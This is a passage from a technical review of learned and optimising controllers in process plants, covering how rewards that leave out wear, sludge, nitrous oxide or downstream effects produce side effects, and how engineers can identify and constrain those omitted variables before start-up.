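The form of the penalty also determines whether one large move is penalised more than several small ones. Suppose a damper has to move from 0 to 1, either in one move or in ten moves of 0.1. A penalty on the squared change, the simplest one that Ahmed and colleagues tested, totals 1 for the single move and 0.1 for the ten small ones. A penalty on the absolute change totals 1 either way. A logarithmic penalty, $\log(1+|\Delta u|)$, totals 0.69 for the single move and 0.95 for the ten. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* uses the absolute and logarithmic forms, and favours the logarithmic one early in training because it allows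 occasional large adjustments.

The absolute penalty fits a part that wears with the distance it travels. The logarithmic penalty comes closer for a part that wears with the number of starts, while the squared penalty wrongly favors many small moves over fewer large ones. A smoother plot therefore doesn't prove less wear, and someone who knows the equipment has to identify what wears it out.

A filter can also limit movement, but limiting the size of each change is weak protection against wear. If engineers allow the oxygen setpoint to change by at most 0.5 mg/L every 15 minutes, a policy that reverses direction at every step can still move it by a total of 48 mg/L a day. A cap on total daily movement would stop this, but to set one, engineers would have to list wear as a concern and know how much movement the valves and blowers can tolerate.

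### The Darmstadt heating network

The Darmstadt engineers tried to limit wear by penalizing switch-ons and using a mask to enforce a minimum run time. The learned policy still shortened the heat and power units' runs, substantially in simulation but only slightly on the real network, where they lasted 10.8 hours compared with 11.2.

The figures from the real network rest on very few runs. In a three-day trial, a unit that averages 10.8 hours a run can complete six or seven runs at most, so one unusually long run changes the average noticeably. The old rules also produced different averages in the two settings, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the simulator or the test conditions. On the real network, the policy scored −297 on its own reward, against −95 for the old rules, so it was not successfully trading wear for reward there.

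Two other behaviors of the policy look more like omissions. Lademann and colleagues report that, in simulation and on the real network, the policy kept the storage tank constantly active and often switched it between charging and discharging. It also left the second heat and power unit idle. They note that using the tank this way steadied the system by adding thermal inertia but did not take advantage of changes in energy prices.

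The switch-on penalty probably didn't count the tank's reversals, since the tank never switched off. The engineers measure wear by the average run of the heat and power units, which leaves out both any valves and pumps that reverse the tank's flow and the uneven ageing from putting every operating hour on one unit. Nobody has shown that the reversals or the uneven use caused damage, and three days would be too short to show it. But the mask has no rule about either, and an assessor who checked only the reported wear figure would miss both.

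### Sludge left in the tanks

Croll and colleagues also tested policies with more actions on the wastewater benchmark. One with seven actions cut costs by 8.1% and met the effluent limits. *Unified control of diverse actions in a wastewater treatment activated sludge system* (2024) reports a similar cut of 8.3% for a seven-action policy on the same benchmark, worth $40,200 a year after the cost of extra sensors.

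When the policy also controlled the removal of surplus sludge, the saving rose to 11.5%, but the effluent exceeded the limits. Sludge disposal was the largest item in the benchmark's operating cost, and the policy avoided most of that cost by removing almost no sludge. The reward included a penalty for the resulting pollution, but the penalty was smaller than the disposal cost avoided. Croll and colleagues suggest that the benchmark sets the cost of pollution too low.

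The reward included pollution but weighted it incorrectly. It penalized pollution without capping it, so a policy would pollute whenever doing so earned a higher total reward. A constraint filter could have stopped this, because the effluent limits were already written down and the simulator already calculated the effluent.

However, the filter would need a long prediction horizon. Sludge typically stays in such a plant for one to several weeks, and the surplus builds up just as slowly. A filter that predicted only the next hour would allow the controller to stop removing sludge, and would allow the same an hour later. By the time it predicted a violation, the tanks could hold more sludge than the plant can remove quickly. The terminal safe set is meant to prevent this by excluding states in which the plant is filling with sludge. Engineers who shorten the horizon and drop the terminal set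 to save computing time lose that protection.

A slow build-up can also distort training. If an episode ends before the sludge causes trouble, the policy's reward reflects the saving but not the later harm. Even with a good filter, a policy trained on this reward would probably remove just enough sludge to keep the effluent at its limit, whereas an experienced operator would normally leave some margin for a storm or a faulty pump. *Unified control of diverse actions in a wastewater treatment activated sludge system* concludes that controlling sludge removal "remains a challenge".

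### Nitrous oxide from aeration

The bacteria that remove nitrogen from wastewater also release nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas roughly 300 times as potent as carbon dioxide by weight. Discharge limits cover only what leaves in the water, so nitrous oxide is missing from both the reward and the listed constraints unless someone adds it.

In *Prioritize effluent quality, operational costs or global warming?* (2021), Stentoft, Munk-Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect of leaving it out. Their controller used model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, and they tested it on a model fitted to data from a small Danish works at Nørre Snede. The controller decided when to switch the air on and off over the next 24 hours. They ran it with four objectives under the same limits on daily average ammonium and total nitrogen, and all four runs met the limits on the example day.

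| What the controller minimised | Nitrous oxide on the example day (kg of carbon dioxide equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen in the effluent | 69 |
| Electricity use | 282 |
| Operating cost, including a tax on discharged nitrogen | 228 |
| Total greenhouse emissions | 65 |
| Nothing (incumbent rules) | 220 |

Minimising electricity raised nitrous oxide by 29% compared with the incumbent rules. In the model, the gas forms faster when the bacteria remove ammonium faster. With less aeration, ammonium builds up, and the bacteria then remove it quickly when the air comes back on. The electricity-saving controller held ammonium at the limit of 1.5 mg/L. Only that listed limit stopped ammonium from rising further, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem leads one to expect.

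The harm from the omission depended heavily on the objective. Minimising effluent nitrogen also left out greenhouse gases, yet it produced almost as little nitrous oxide as the controller that targeted them. Minimising cost did only 4% worse than the old rules on that day. Much of the problem existed before optimisation, since over 51 days spread across 13 months, total greenhouse emissions under the electricity and cost objectives averaged about 13% and 10% above those under the old rules.

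A filter with these limits would not have intervened, since no run broke them. A tighter limit would have helped, but only incidentally. When Stentoft and colleagues lowered the ammonium limit below 0.8 mg/L, the four objectives gave similar results, because meeting the limit left the controller almost no freedom. Under the electricity and cost objectives, however, greenhouse emissions rose as the limit was relaxed to about 1.4 mg/L, then fell slowly as it was relaxed further, because the air was on so rarely. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1.4 mg/L under those objectives would therefore have raised emissions slightly.

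Putting emissions into the objective worked better. Minimising a weighted mix of cost and emissions cut emissions by 42% and raised cost by about 20%, compared with minimising cost alone. A fairly wide range of weights beat the existing rules on both cost and emissions.

Other work suggests that some emissions may be avoidable without worsening effluent quality or raising costs. In *Nitrous oxide reduction in wastewater treatment plants*, Santín, Meneses and colleagues (2023) started from a common strategy that adjusts oxygen to hold ammonium at a setpoint, which does well on effluent quality and cost but emits a lot of nitrous oxide. They added a second controller for the flow of water recirculated between tanks. In simulation, this cut nitrous oxide by 27% in one period and 31% in another, while effluent quality improved slightly and costs fell.

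The two studies differ on how oxygen affects nitrous oxide emissions. In the Danish model, emissions fall when the plant aerates enough to keep ammonium low. Santín and colleagues reduced them by lowering oxygen so far that other bacteria turned the nitrous oxide into harmless nitrogen gas, but they warn that their model leaves out some of the ways nitrous oxide forms. An assessor should therefore not accept a minimum oxygen level in place of a nitrous oxide limit. A filter needs either a measurement of nitrous oxide or a model checked at that plant.

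### A cost reward and a life-cycle reward

One possible remedy for missing objectives is a broader reward. In *Optimal control towards sustainable wastewater treatment plants based on multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this on a simulated treatment plant in Jiangsu, China, where two policies chose the oxygen setpoint and the dose of a chemical that removes phosphorus. One reward covered operating cost. The other was based on life-cycle assessment, which adds up environmental effects along the chain of supply and disposal. It weighted energy at 0.38, greenhouse gases at 0.36 and eutrophication (the over-fertilising of rivers and lakes) at 0.26. Both rewards penalised breaches of the discharge standard.

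Over ten simulated days, the cost reward lowered greenhouse emissions by 1,012 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with fixed setpoints. The life-cycle reward lowered them by only 722 kg, although it was the only one of the two that included them. Electricity and chemicals cost money and also cause emissions, so spending less on them reduced emissions too. But eutrophication rose by 4 kg of phosphate equivalent under the cost reward and by 2 kg under the life-cycle reward, even though the life-cycle reward included it.

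The cost policy therefore exploited an omitted objective, but only mildly. It reduced the average oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 0.9 mg/L and used up some of the margin below the discharge standard. A filter that enforced the standard would not have intervened. Chen and colleagues consider the two rewards comparable in overall performance, and the case for the broader reward is not strong on their figures. Its main advantage is that the trade-off is written down, so someone can change the weight on eutrophication.

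They also tried a much stricter discharge standard with the life-cycle reward. Over the ten days, eutrophication fell by 10 kg of phosphate equivalent, but energy use rose by 4,388 kWh and greenhouse emissions rose by 3,730 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 373 kg for each kilogram of phosphate equivalent avoided. The reward included both energy and emissions, but the penalty for breaking the standard outweighed them. The stricter limit shifted harm from eutrophication to energy use and emissions, much as the cap on the first pump shifted harm in the two-pump example. A filter enforcing the same standard would have had the same effect.

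The simulated cost of meeting the stricter standard may also be too low. The policy raised the average chemical dose to 2.6 times its fixed level. The chemical contains aluminium, which can inhibit the bacteria that remove phosphorus and ammonium. The simulator did not include this effect, so heavy dosing looked safer for the bacteria than it would be in a real tank.

### Product quality and the next unit downstream

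A cement kiln optimiser offers a useful analogy for product quality, although it does not use reinforcement learning. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for kiln settings that minimise the predicted concentration of nitrogen oxides, using models fitted to two years of data from a North American plant. The objective does not include the quality or quantity of clinker, the kiln's product. After each search, separate models predict the clinker flow and the free lime, which is unreacted lime that indicates whether the kiln has processed the material properly. The system discards settings predicted to take either outside its permitted range.

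This check failed in only 21 of 3,959 trials. The low rate is encouraging, but the search was tightly limited. Each of seven settings could move by at most 5%, total fuel could not rise, the raw material stayed fixed, and penalties discouraged settings unlike those the plant had used before. A policy with more freedom could damage quality more often. The check can act as a constraint filter because the engineers named free lime as something to protect.

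Neither the objective nor the two checks include carbon monoxide. Fayaz and colleagues note that staged combustion, an established way of reducing nitrogen oxides in a kiln, may increase carbon monoxide. They had also built a model that predicts carbon monoxide at this plant, so a third check would probably have been easy to add. The optimiser minimises nitrogen oxides at the kiln inlet, but the public is exposed to emissions from the stack. There were no stack measurements, so the projected benefit assumes that stack emissions fall in proportion to nitrogen oxides at the inlet.

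Harm to a downstream unit follows a similar pattern, illustrated here with two hypothetical examples. In a mineral plant, a mill grinds ore and flotation cells then separate out the valuable particles. A policy rewarded for the mill's throughput would tend to grind more coarsely, and flotation recovers less from coarse particles. In a row of distillation columns, a policy rewarded for saving steam in one column could let more impurity through, and the next column would then need extra steam to remove it. In both cases, the policy would stay within every limit on the first unit.

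A filter can help by enforcing a limit at the boundary between units, such as a maximum particle size. But the load that a downstream unit can accept changes with its feed, its condition and its other work, so a fixed limit will be too loose on some days and needlessly tight on others, unless the filter's model covers both units. An alternative is to put the downstream unit's requirements into the reward, as the Big West debutaniser's engineers did for the alkylation unit.

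The sludge case probably belongs here too. The benchmark that Croll and colleagues used includes a cost for sludge disposal but no digester, the tank in which many treatment plants turn sludge into biogas. At a plant with a digester, a policy that stopped removing sludge would deprive the digester of its feed. In the Jiangsu model, biogas offsets about 15% of the plant's energy use, so the loss would be substantial.

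Digesters may also get learned controllers. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to maximise biogas from a full-scale digester while penalising instability. If a plant ran both kinds of policy with separate rewards, the digester's policy would have to handle whatever sludge flow the other policy sent.

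### How much of this happened in real plants

Of the process plants described above, only the Darmstadt network actually ran under a learned policy, and only for three days. The Danish and cement studies used real plant data but calculated their results with models. Yunus and colleagues trained their digester policy on 2.7 years of simulated operation. Every clear case of improving a reward or objective at the expense of something else comes from a simulation or a fitted model.

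Simulation can overstate the danger. No operator was present to notice that sludge removal had stopped, and the prices in a benchmark may be less realistic than a plant owner's. Simulation can also understate the danger, because most simulators do not calculate wear. Croll and colleagues recognised the oxygen swings as harmful because they knew what such swings do to equipment.

The lack of published failures from working plants is weak evidence that none have occurred. Wear can take years to show, and the first unattended trial at Yokkaichi lasted only 35 days. When a pump fails early, the cause could be the controller, maintenance, feed quality or chance, and few plants have an identical unit under the old controller for comparison. Some quantities also aren't measured, such as nitrogen oxide emissions from the cement plant's stack.

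A vendor gains nothing by publicizing a failure, and an owner who reports higher emissions may face questions from a regulator. Engineers who find a problem in simulation will usually correct the reward and publish only the corrected version. These reasons for silence are plausible but undocumented, and nobody can tell from the published record how common such failures are.

| Case | Reward or objective | Listed limits | What got worse | Could a filter have stopped it? | Evidence |
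|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setpoints, wastewater benchmark | Energy, sludge disposal, charge for pollution | Effluent quality | Setpoints swung between extremes, which would wear equipment | Only with an added limit on movement | Reinforcement learning, simulated |
| Heat and power units, Darmstadt | Energy and maintenance costs, with penalties for starts, short runs and temperature errors | Three-hour minimum run, buffer temperature | Average run of 4.4 hours, against 15.6 under the old rules | Not with a three-hour minimum | Reinforcement learning, simulated; 10.8 hours against 11.2 over three real days |
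| Sludge removal, wastewater benchmark | Energy, sludge disposal, charge for pollution | Effluent quality, not enforced | Effluent broke its limits while costs fell by 11.5% | Yes, if it looked far enough ahead | Reinforcement learning, simulated |
| Aeration, Nørre Snede | Electricity use | Ammonium and total nitrogen | Nitrous oxide 29% above the old rules on the example day | No, all limits held | Predictive control, model fitted to plant data |
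| Cost reward, Jiangsu works | Operating cost | Discharge standard | Eutrophication up by 4 kg of phosphate equivalent in ten days | Not with the existing standard | Reinforcement learning, simulated |
| Stricter standard, Jiangsu works | Energy, greenhouse gases, eutrophication | Stricter discharge standard | Greenhouse emissions up by 3,730 kg in ten days | No, meeting the limit caused the rise | Reinforcement learning, simulated |
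| Cement kiln | Nitrogen oxides at the kiln inlet | Small changes to settings, no extra fuel, checks on clinker flow and free lime | Predicted quality or output failed the check in 21 of 3,959 trials | Yes, the check rejected those settings | Conventional optimiser, models fitted to plant data |

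## Finding the omitted variables before start-up

In most of the cases above, people recognised the harm because they already knew where to look. An engineer preparing a new controller has to find the omitted variables without that knowledge. A reasonable search is to collect candidate variables from the plant's documents, run the policy offline and rank the variables by how far they move, show the results to people who know the plant, and then decide how to write down whatever they object to. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole sequence, but two cooling trials provide good field evidence for parts of it.

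### The commercial cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building controls. The controller chose setpoints for two chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool a building's air. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller picked 12 values, including water temperatures and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run.

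The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Everything else the owners cared about had to enter as a constraint, and there were 83 constraints in the end. Of these, 59 concerned the actions themselves, so software could check them before sending anything to the plant. The other 24 concerned later measurements, such as water temperatures, and checking them required a forecast. At each step the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements for each one. The controller then discarded combinations likely to break a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed, which amounts to a constraint filter built into the policy. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

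To limit wear, one constraint prevented the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching a chiller off, the controller therefore had to predict whether the remaining ones could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team used hand-written rules for this decision instead. Limiting wear also meant sharing running hours evenly among the chillers over several weeks, an even longer period. The team did not let the learned controller choose the order in which chillers started.

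Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex than the old rules, which the team had tuned beforehand. It kept to the measurement limits about as often as the old rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are two field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

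Alternating the controllers daily is a good way to measure energy use, but it measures wear poorly because both controllers used the same chillers. Nobody could have attributed a worn bearing at the end of the three months to either one.

Luo and colleagues report that facility managers can easily tell whether a particular situation breaks a constraint, but find it very difficult to list all the constraints in advance, which they had never needed to do before. Some of the constraints were also awkward to write as mathematics. One temperature limit used nested maximums and minimums over six other quantities, some of which changed over time. If experienced managers working with a specialist team could not produce a complete list in advance, an assessor should not assume that another plant's list is complete because experienced people wrote it.

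### Collecting candidates from documents

A desk exercise is still the right place to start, because much of what a reward omits is already written down somewhere. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established form of hazard analysis to learned policies. Its first step is to list losses, such as injury or damaged equipment, before discussing any limits. That order helps here too, because asking what the owner would hate to lose brings up things that asking about limits does not.

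Hazard studies are the obvious first source. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the plant design asking what would happen if, for example, a flow were reversed, or were higher or lower than intended. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) place the study at the detailed design stage, usually long before anyone trains a policy, so the team considered departures from the operation that the designers had in mind. A policy that holds a reactor at the top of its permitted temperature range for months does not count as a departure in the study, even if the designers expected the plant to spend a few hours a year there.

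Permits add emissions and annual totals that no control loop tracks. Product specifications add the properties that a laboratory tests once a shift. Maintenance records are especially useful because they show what fails and often why, so engineers can decide whether to track starts, hours, valve travel or temperature. Some sites also keep integrity operating windows, limits meant to control corrosion and similar damage. Finally, operators of the next unit downstream can state what feed they need, including how fast it may change, a limit that the upstream unit's specification rarely includes.

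Senczyszyn and colleagues also classify the ways an action can be unsafe: too large or too small, too early or too late, missing when needed, or right in kind but wrong for the context. Checking a policy's setpoints against these categories turns up candidate omitted variables that a list of measurements would not. For example, lowering the oxygen in a treatment tank may be harmless on a dry day but harmful an hour before a storm. Their own demonstration uses a simulated delivery drone, and they state that the method gives no formal guarantee for a neural network.

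### Ranking variables by how far they move

The documents will produce far more candidates than anyone can study closely. Running the policy offline shows which ones it affects. For each variable outside the reward, the engineer calculates a daily figure under the incumbent controller and under the new policy, and scores the difference:

$$D_j=\frac{\lvert \bar m_j^{\text{new}}-\bar m_j^{\text{old}}\rvert}{s_j}$$

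$\bar m_j$ is the average daily figure for variable $j$, and $s_j$ is its day-to-day standard deviation under the incumbent. If a valve normally reverses 30 times a day with a standard deviation of 5, and the policy reverses it 90 times, the reversal count scores 12. A flow that rises from 100 to 104 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 1.

The choice of daily figure matters more than the formula. The average oxygen setpoint can stay the same while the setpoint swings between its extremes, so each variable needs a daily average, maximum, minimum, total movement and number of reversals. For each machine, the figures needed are the number of starts and the running hours. These figures would have put the idle second heat and power unit and the constantly reversing storage tank in Darmstadt near the top of the list.

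A simulator gives the new figures directly. Without one, engineers can feed logged plant states to the policy and record what it would have done. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a live version called shadow mode, in which the policy receives current sensor data but its decisions only go into a log. Both methods show how the policy's setpoints would differ from the incumbent's, but not how the plant would have responded, because the incumbent was in control throughout. To estimate the response, engineers need a model that predicts the effect of an action.

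Such a model can wrongly make the policy look harmless. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the old rules, which were deterministic and had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on these data often ignored the actions and predicted from the plant's state alone. Their prediction errors were still small because the actions in the data hardly varied. If an engineer used one of these networks for the ranking, every variable would score close to zero whatever the policy did.

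Luo and colleagues caught the fault by changing one action in the model's input, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. They built a few dozen such tests and made the combined score the main criterion for deploying a model. Selecting the inputs carefully fixed most of the problem. The networks still didn't learn how much energy an extra condenser pump uses until the team trained them only on data from the learned controller and discarded about ten times as much data from the old rules. Before start-up there are no data from the learned controller, so engineers may have to make small deliberate changes to the running plant to find out what each setting does.

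The cooling controller used 50 of the 176 available measurements as inputs. That is sensible for prediction, but a ranking should cover all 176, because a measurement that doesn't help predict energy may well be the one that records the damage.

### A test case with a known answer

Engineers can check the ranking on a simulated plant where they know what the reward omits. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, published a suitable one, the Industrial Benchmark, based on experience at Siemens with gas and wind turbines. A policy adjusts three controls, called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. The reward is

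$$r=-(\text{consumption})-3\times(\text{fatigue})$$

Leaving aside delays, noise and a part of consumption that depends on the shift control, the two terms come from

$$\text{operating cost}=\exp\!\left(\frac{2\ell+4v+2.5h}{100}\right),\qquad \text{basic fatigue}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100}-0.01h^2\right)$$

where $v$ is velocity, $h$ is gain and $\ell$ is an outside load that the policy cannot change. Raising velocity or gain increases the cost and reduces fatigue. At a load of 70, the equations give:

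| Velocity and gain | Operating cost | Basic fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 4 | 300 |
| Both 50 | 105 | 61 |
| Both 100 | 2,697 | 0 |

If an engineer deletes the fatigue term, the best policy sets velocity and gain to zero. Compared with the middle setting, this cuts operating cost by 96% but raises basic fatigue almost fivefold. All the controls are still between 0 and 100, so a filter enforcing those limits has nothing to correct. The middle setting is better under the full reward. Actual fatigue varies randomly between a third of the basic figure and all of it, but the total penalty is at most 287 for the middle setting and at least 304 for the zero setting. If the engineer deletes the consumption term instead, the setting in the bottom row scores as well as any other, even though its operating cost is 26 times that of the middle setting.

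A sound ranking should put fatigue at the top after the first deletion and consumption at the top after the second. This test is easy because the benchmark reports both quantities at every step.

Changing the reward's weights can also show whether protecting one objective worsens others. In *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy on this benchmark that accepts the weights as inputs, so a user can change them without retraining. Raising the weight on fatigue lowered fatigue but increased consumption. The team also added a penalty for moving the shift control, which the original reward lacks. Raising that penalty's weight calmed the movements without making the other results worse. Such differences are useful to know before people debate priorities.

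Researchers also disagree about what the benchmark's reward omits. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the original reward flawed because it encourages inaction, and they add a large penalty for missing a target output. They treat the benchmark's load as a target that velocity should reach, whereas Hein and colleagues define it as an outside influence, like the demand on a power station. The original reward omits the plant's main purpose only if load is a target, and nobody could determine that from the reward formula alone.

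Gu and colleagues also trained each of three learning algorithms 50 times on the same reward. With two of the algorithms, some runs solved the task and others got stuck on a very poor policy. One failed run drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of data-centre control, describes sensitivity to reward design and training settings as "documented but unresolved". Engineers should therefore rank variables for the exact policy they plan to install, because another policy trained on the same reward may behave quite differently.

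### Asking experts about concrete situations

A high score shows only that something changed, and the change may be an improvement or may not matter. The cooling controller often ran its condenser water colder than the old rules did. This made the cooling towers work harder, but the chillers saved more energy than the extra energy the towers used. The ranking would flag the towers, and someone who maintains them would have to judge whether the extra work is acceptable.

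The managers' ability to recognise a violation is most useful here. Engineers can take the highest-scoring variables, find the hours or weeks in which the policy and the incumbent differ most, and show the plots to the people concerned. They should ask "what is wrong with this?" rather than "which constraints are missing?" They should also include plots of some ordinary periods, because the ranking may have missed something that an expert would see at once.

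Who attends matters because control-room operators, maintenance and laboratory staff, whoever is responsible for the discharge permit and an operator from the next unit each recognise different problems. A control-room operator, for example, may notice an odd valve pattern but know nothing about the permit. The time scale of the plots also matters, because a six-hour plot can't show sludge building up over three weeks.

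When an expert objects, the engineer should ask what change would remove the objection. If the objection is "too many starts," an answer such as "I would accept six a day" is close to a constraint. The engineer can then apply the draft rule to the rest of the data and show the expert the cases it flags. If the expert considers half of them harmless, the rule is wrong. Luo and colleagues found their constraints through a similar back-and-forth, comparing the controller's decisions with those of the old rules, although much of that happened during the live trials. Operators at Yokkaichi entered the policy's suggestions by hand for six months, which probably also helped reveal missing constraints.

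### A price or a limit

For each confirmed objective, the engineers now choose between a reward term, which gives the quantity a weight in the reward, and a limit. The two are easy to confuse because a penalty for breaking a limit looks like a limit but is a reward term.

Suppose a permit allows 100 units of emissions a day, and each unit above that saves the plant 8, up to 50 extra units. The engineers add a fine of 5 to the reward for each unit above 100. The policy still gains 3 on every extra unit, so it emits 150, just as it would with no fine. Raising the fine to 7 reduces the gain to 1 per unit, but the policy still emits 150. It stops at 100 only when the fine exceeds 8.

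*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) restates for control problems the general rule that a fine on violations can replace a limit if the fine is at least as large as the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the amount the plant would gain if the limit were one unit looser (here 8). But this amount changes. If fuel prices rise and each extra unit saves 12, a fine of 10 that worked last year is now too small, even though nobody has changed the reward.

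Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the looser practice of adding the whole quantity to the objective with a fixed weight instead of penalising only the excess. The weight sets a trade-off, and optimisation determines the resulting level. In one of their examples, reaching a required level took seven full training runs with different weights. In another, no weight gives the required level, because the result jumps past it at a certain weight. Below that weight the requirement has no effect, and above it the optimiser sacrifices far more performance than the requirement demands. A machine that is cheapest to run either at full capacity or not at all could produce the same jump.

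The argument about accountability matters most to an assessor. If someone raises a limit from 100 to 120, others can see the change and object, whereas lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.6 may have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues don't object to weights for soft preferences, and many omitted objectives are soft. If an extra start causes €40 of wear on a chiller, then €40 is the right penalty, and a hard limit would only prevent worthwhile starts. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people they worked with. Owners may usually know that they dislike wear but not what it costs.

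If a model of the wear exists, the reward can include wear directly. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) did this for a simulated electric motor whose shaft would wear out in 3.4 seconds at full load. They wanted the shaft to last 9 seconds, so they penalised the gap between its predicted and desired remaining life. After about 1,500 training runs, the policy made the shaft last roughly that long. But they knew the exact wear law and the starting condition, and few plants have this information for a valve.

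Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, tried a compromise on the chillers of an Australian university. They ranked the most important constraints inside the reward, so that the policy earned nothing for saving energy until it had met them all. They included less important ones, such as keeping the chillers above their minimum load and avoiding frequent switching, as weighted terms. Over a two-month evaluation, the policy used 28% less electricity than the existing rules but broke the minimum-load limit more often, for short periods when little cooling was needed. If the minimum load protects the machines, it should have been a hard limit instead of a weighted term.

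As a rule, a quantity needs a hard limit in the constraint filter if a permit or product specification covers it, or if it can cause sudden damage. The filter's prediction horizon must be long enough for the quantity to respond. Something the owner would willingly trade for money at a known rate belongs in the reward. If engineers can neither price an effect nor predict it, they can leave the setting that causes it to the incumbent controller, as the cooling team did with the order of the chillers.

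### Limits on movement

Many forms of wear depend on how a setpoint moves, so penalizing or limiting its level doesn't capture them. An ordinary shield checks whether the current state is acceptable. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) construct shields that also limit the rate of change, how fast that rate changes, and so on.

The second of these addresses a weakness of simple rate limits. Under the earlier example of a 0.5 mg/L limit on each 15-minute change, an oxygen setpoint could repeatedly rise by 0.5 and fall straight back, moving a total of 48 mg/L a day. If the shield also requires successive changes to differ by no more than 0.5, the policy can't go directly from +0.5 to −0.5 and has to pause for a step in between. Repeated up-and-down moves then add up to 24 mg/L a day. The policy can still sweep steadily up and down over a range of 2.5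 mg/L, which adds up to 40 mg/L a day. The second limit therefore protects parts that suffer from sudden reversals but does little for those that wear with distance travelled.

A shield of this kind has to remember past states. Cano and colleagues prove that the last $k$ states are enough to enforce a limit of order $k$ and that in some cases fewer are not, so a limit on successive changes needs two. The number of possible histories grows quickly with $k$, and their faster method saves time by discarding histories that already break a simpler limit. For a simulated vehicle on a grid of about 540 by 120 positions, it built the shield in 24 seconds, while the other two methods exceeded the one-minute cut-off. With a higher top speed, all three methods exceeded it. They tested only vehicle models, not process plants.

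The two-hour chiller rule would fit this method badly. At five-minute steps, it covers 24 past on/off states, which have almost 17 million possible combinations. A timer counting the minutes since the last switch does the same job. Rate-of-change shields make more sense for continuous setpoints over a few steps.

Movement limits can also reduce safety. In the vehicle model, a safe position near a wall becomes unsafe once the shield limits braking, because the vehicle may no longer be able to stop in time. Similarly, a plant that can change its setpoints only slowly has to react earlier to rising pressure. When a movement limit exists only to reduce wear, engineers should let a safety limit override it.

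### Limits that leave no action

A thorough search produces a long list of constraints, which can stop the controller from working if they conflict. Suppose one rule requires a water flow of at least 900 litres a minute to protect a chiller, another allows at most 400 through each pump, and a third allows only two pumps. Each rule is reasonable, but two pumps can deliver at most 800 litres a minute within the limit, so no action satisfies all three.

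Luo and colleagues ran into this on real plants. At some steps their software discarded every candidate action, and control went back to the old rules. They also found that the old rules had sometimes led to actions that the constraints denied to the learned controller, and had sometimes broken limits that turned out to be too tight. They then worked with Trane to find the conflicting limits and relax them.

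Engineers can find many of these problems before start-up by applying the full list of constraints to a year of logged operation. They count the steps at which the constraints would have ruled out every action, and the hours in which the existing controller broke each limit. If the controller often broke a limit and nobody minded, that limit is probably too tight.

Engineers should be careful about loosening a limit just to fit the log. The incumbent controller may have reached a high temperature for ten minutes a week, but a policy that earns more reward at high temperatures will stay there all week if the limit permits it. Limiting the time spent above the old value is safer than raising the limit without restricting the time.

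### Variables that nobody measures or thinks of

The ranking can only include quantities that a sensor records or a simulator calculates. If nobody measures nitrous oxide above a treatment tank, it has no score, however much the policy increases it. Engineers may still identify it as a candidate from the documents, and they can then hire a portable analyser, take samples or schedule an earlier inspection. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* argues that an analyst should know which types of hazard remain uninvestigated as well as which ones the analysis has found. A list of candidates that nobody could measure provides some of this information, and an assessor should ask to see it.

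With a faulty sensor, a quantity can seem to be measured when it isn't. In one of the cooling plants, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, because the main thermometer would then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the chiller's thermometer had drifted. But if the main one had drifted, the water would have been 2°F too warm even though the readings satisfied every listed constraint, and the ranking would have used the same wrong reading.

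The procedure cannot find a variable that is missing from the documents, the data and the experts' experience. Experts recognise trouble they have seen before, but a learned policy may run the plant in a way nobody has seen. Additional meetings help less and less, and there is no way to calculate how many variables are left to find.

The search also covers only one version of the policy. The cooling controller retrained its networks every day on the latest data, so the version a team examined before start-up was out of date within 24 hours. If a plant does the same, its engineers have to repeat at least the ranking on a schedule, or freeze the policy between reviews.

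## Monitors based on operating envelopes

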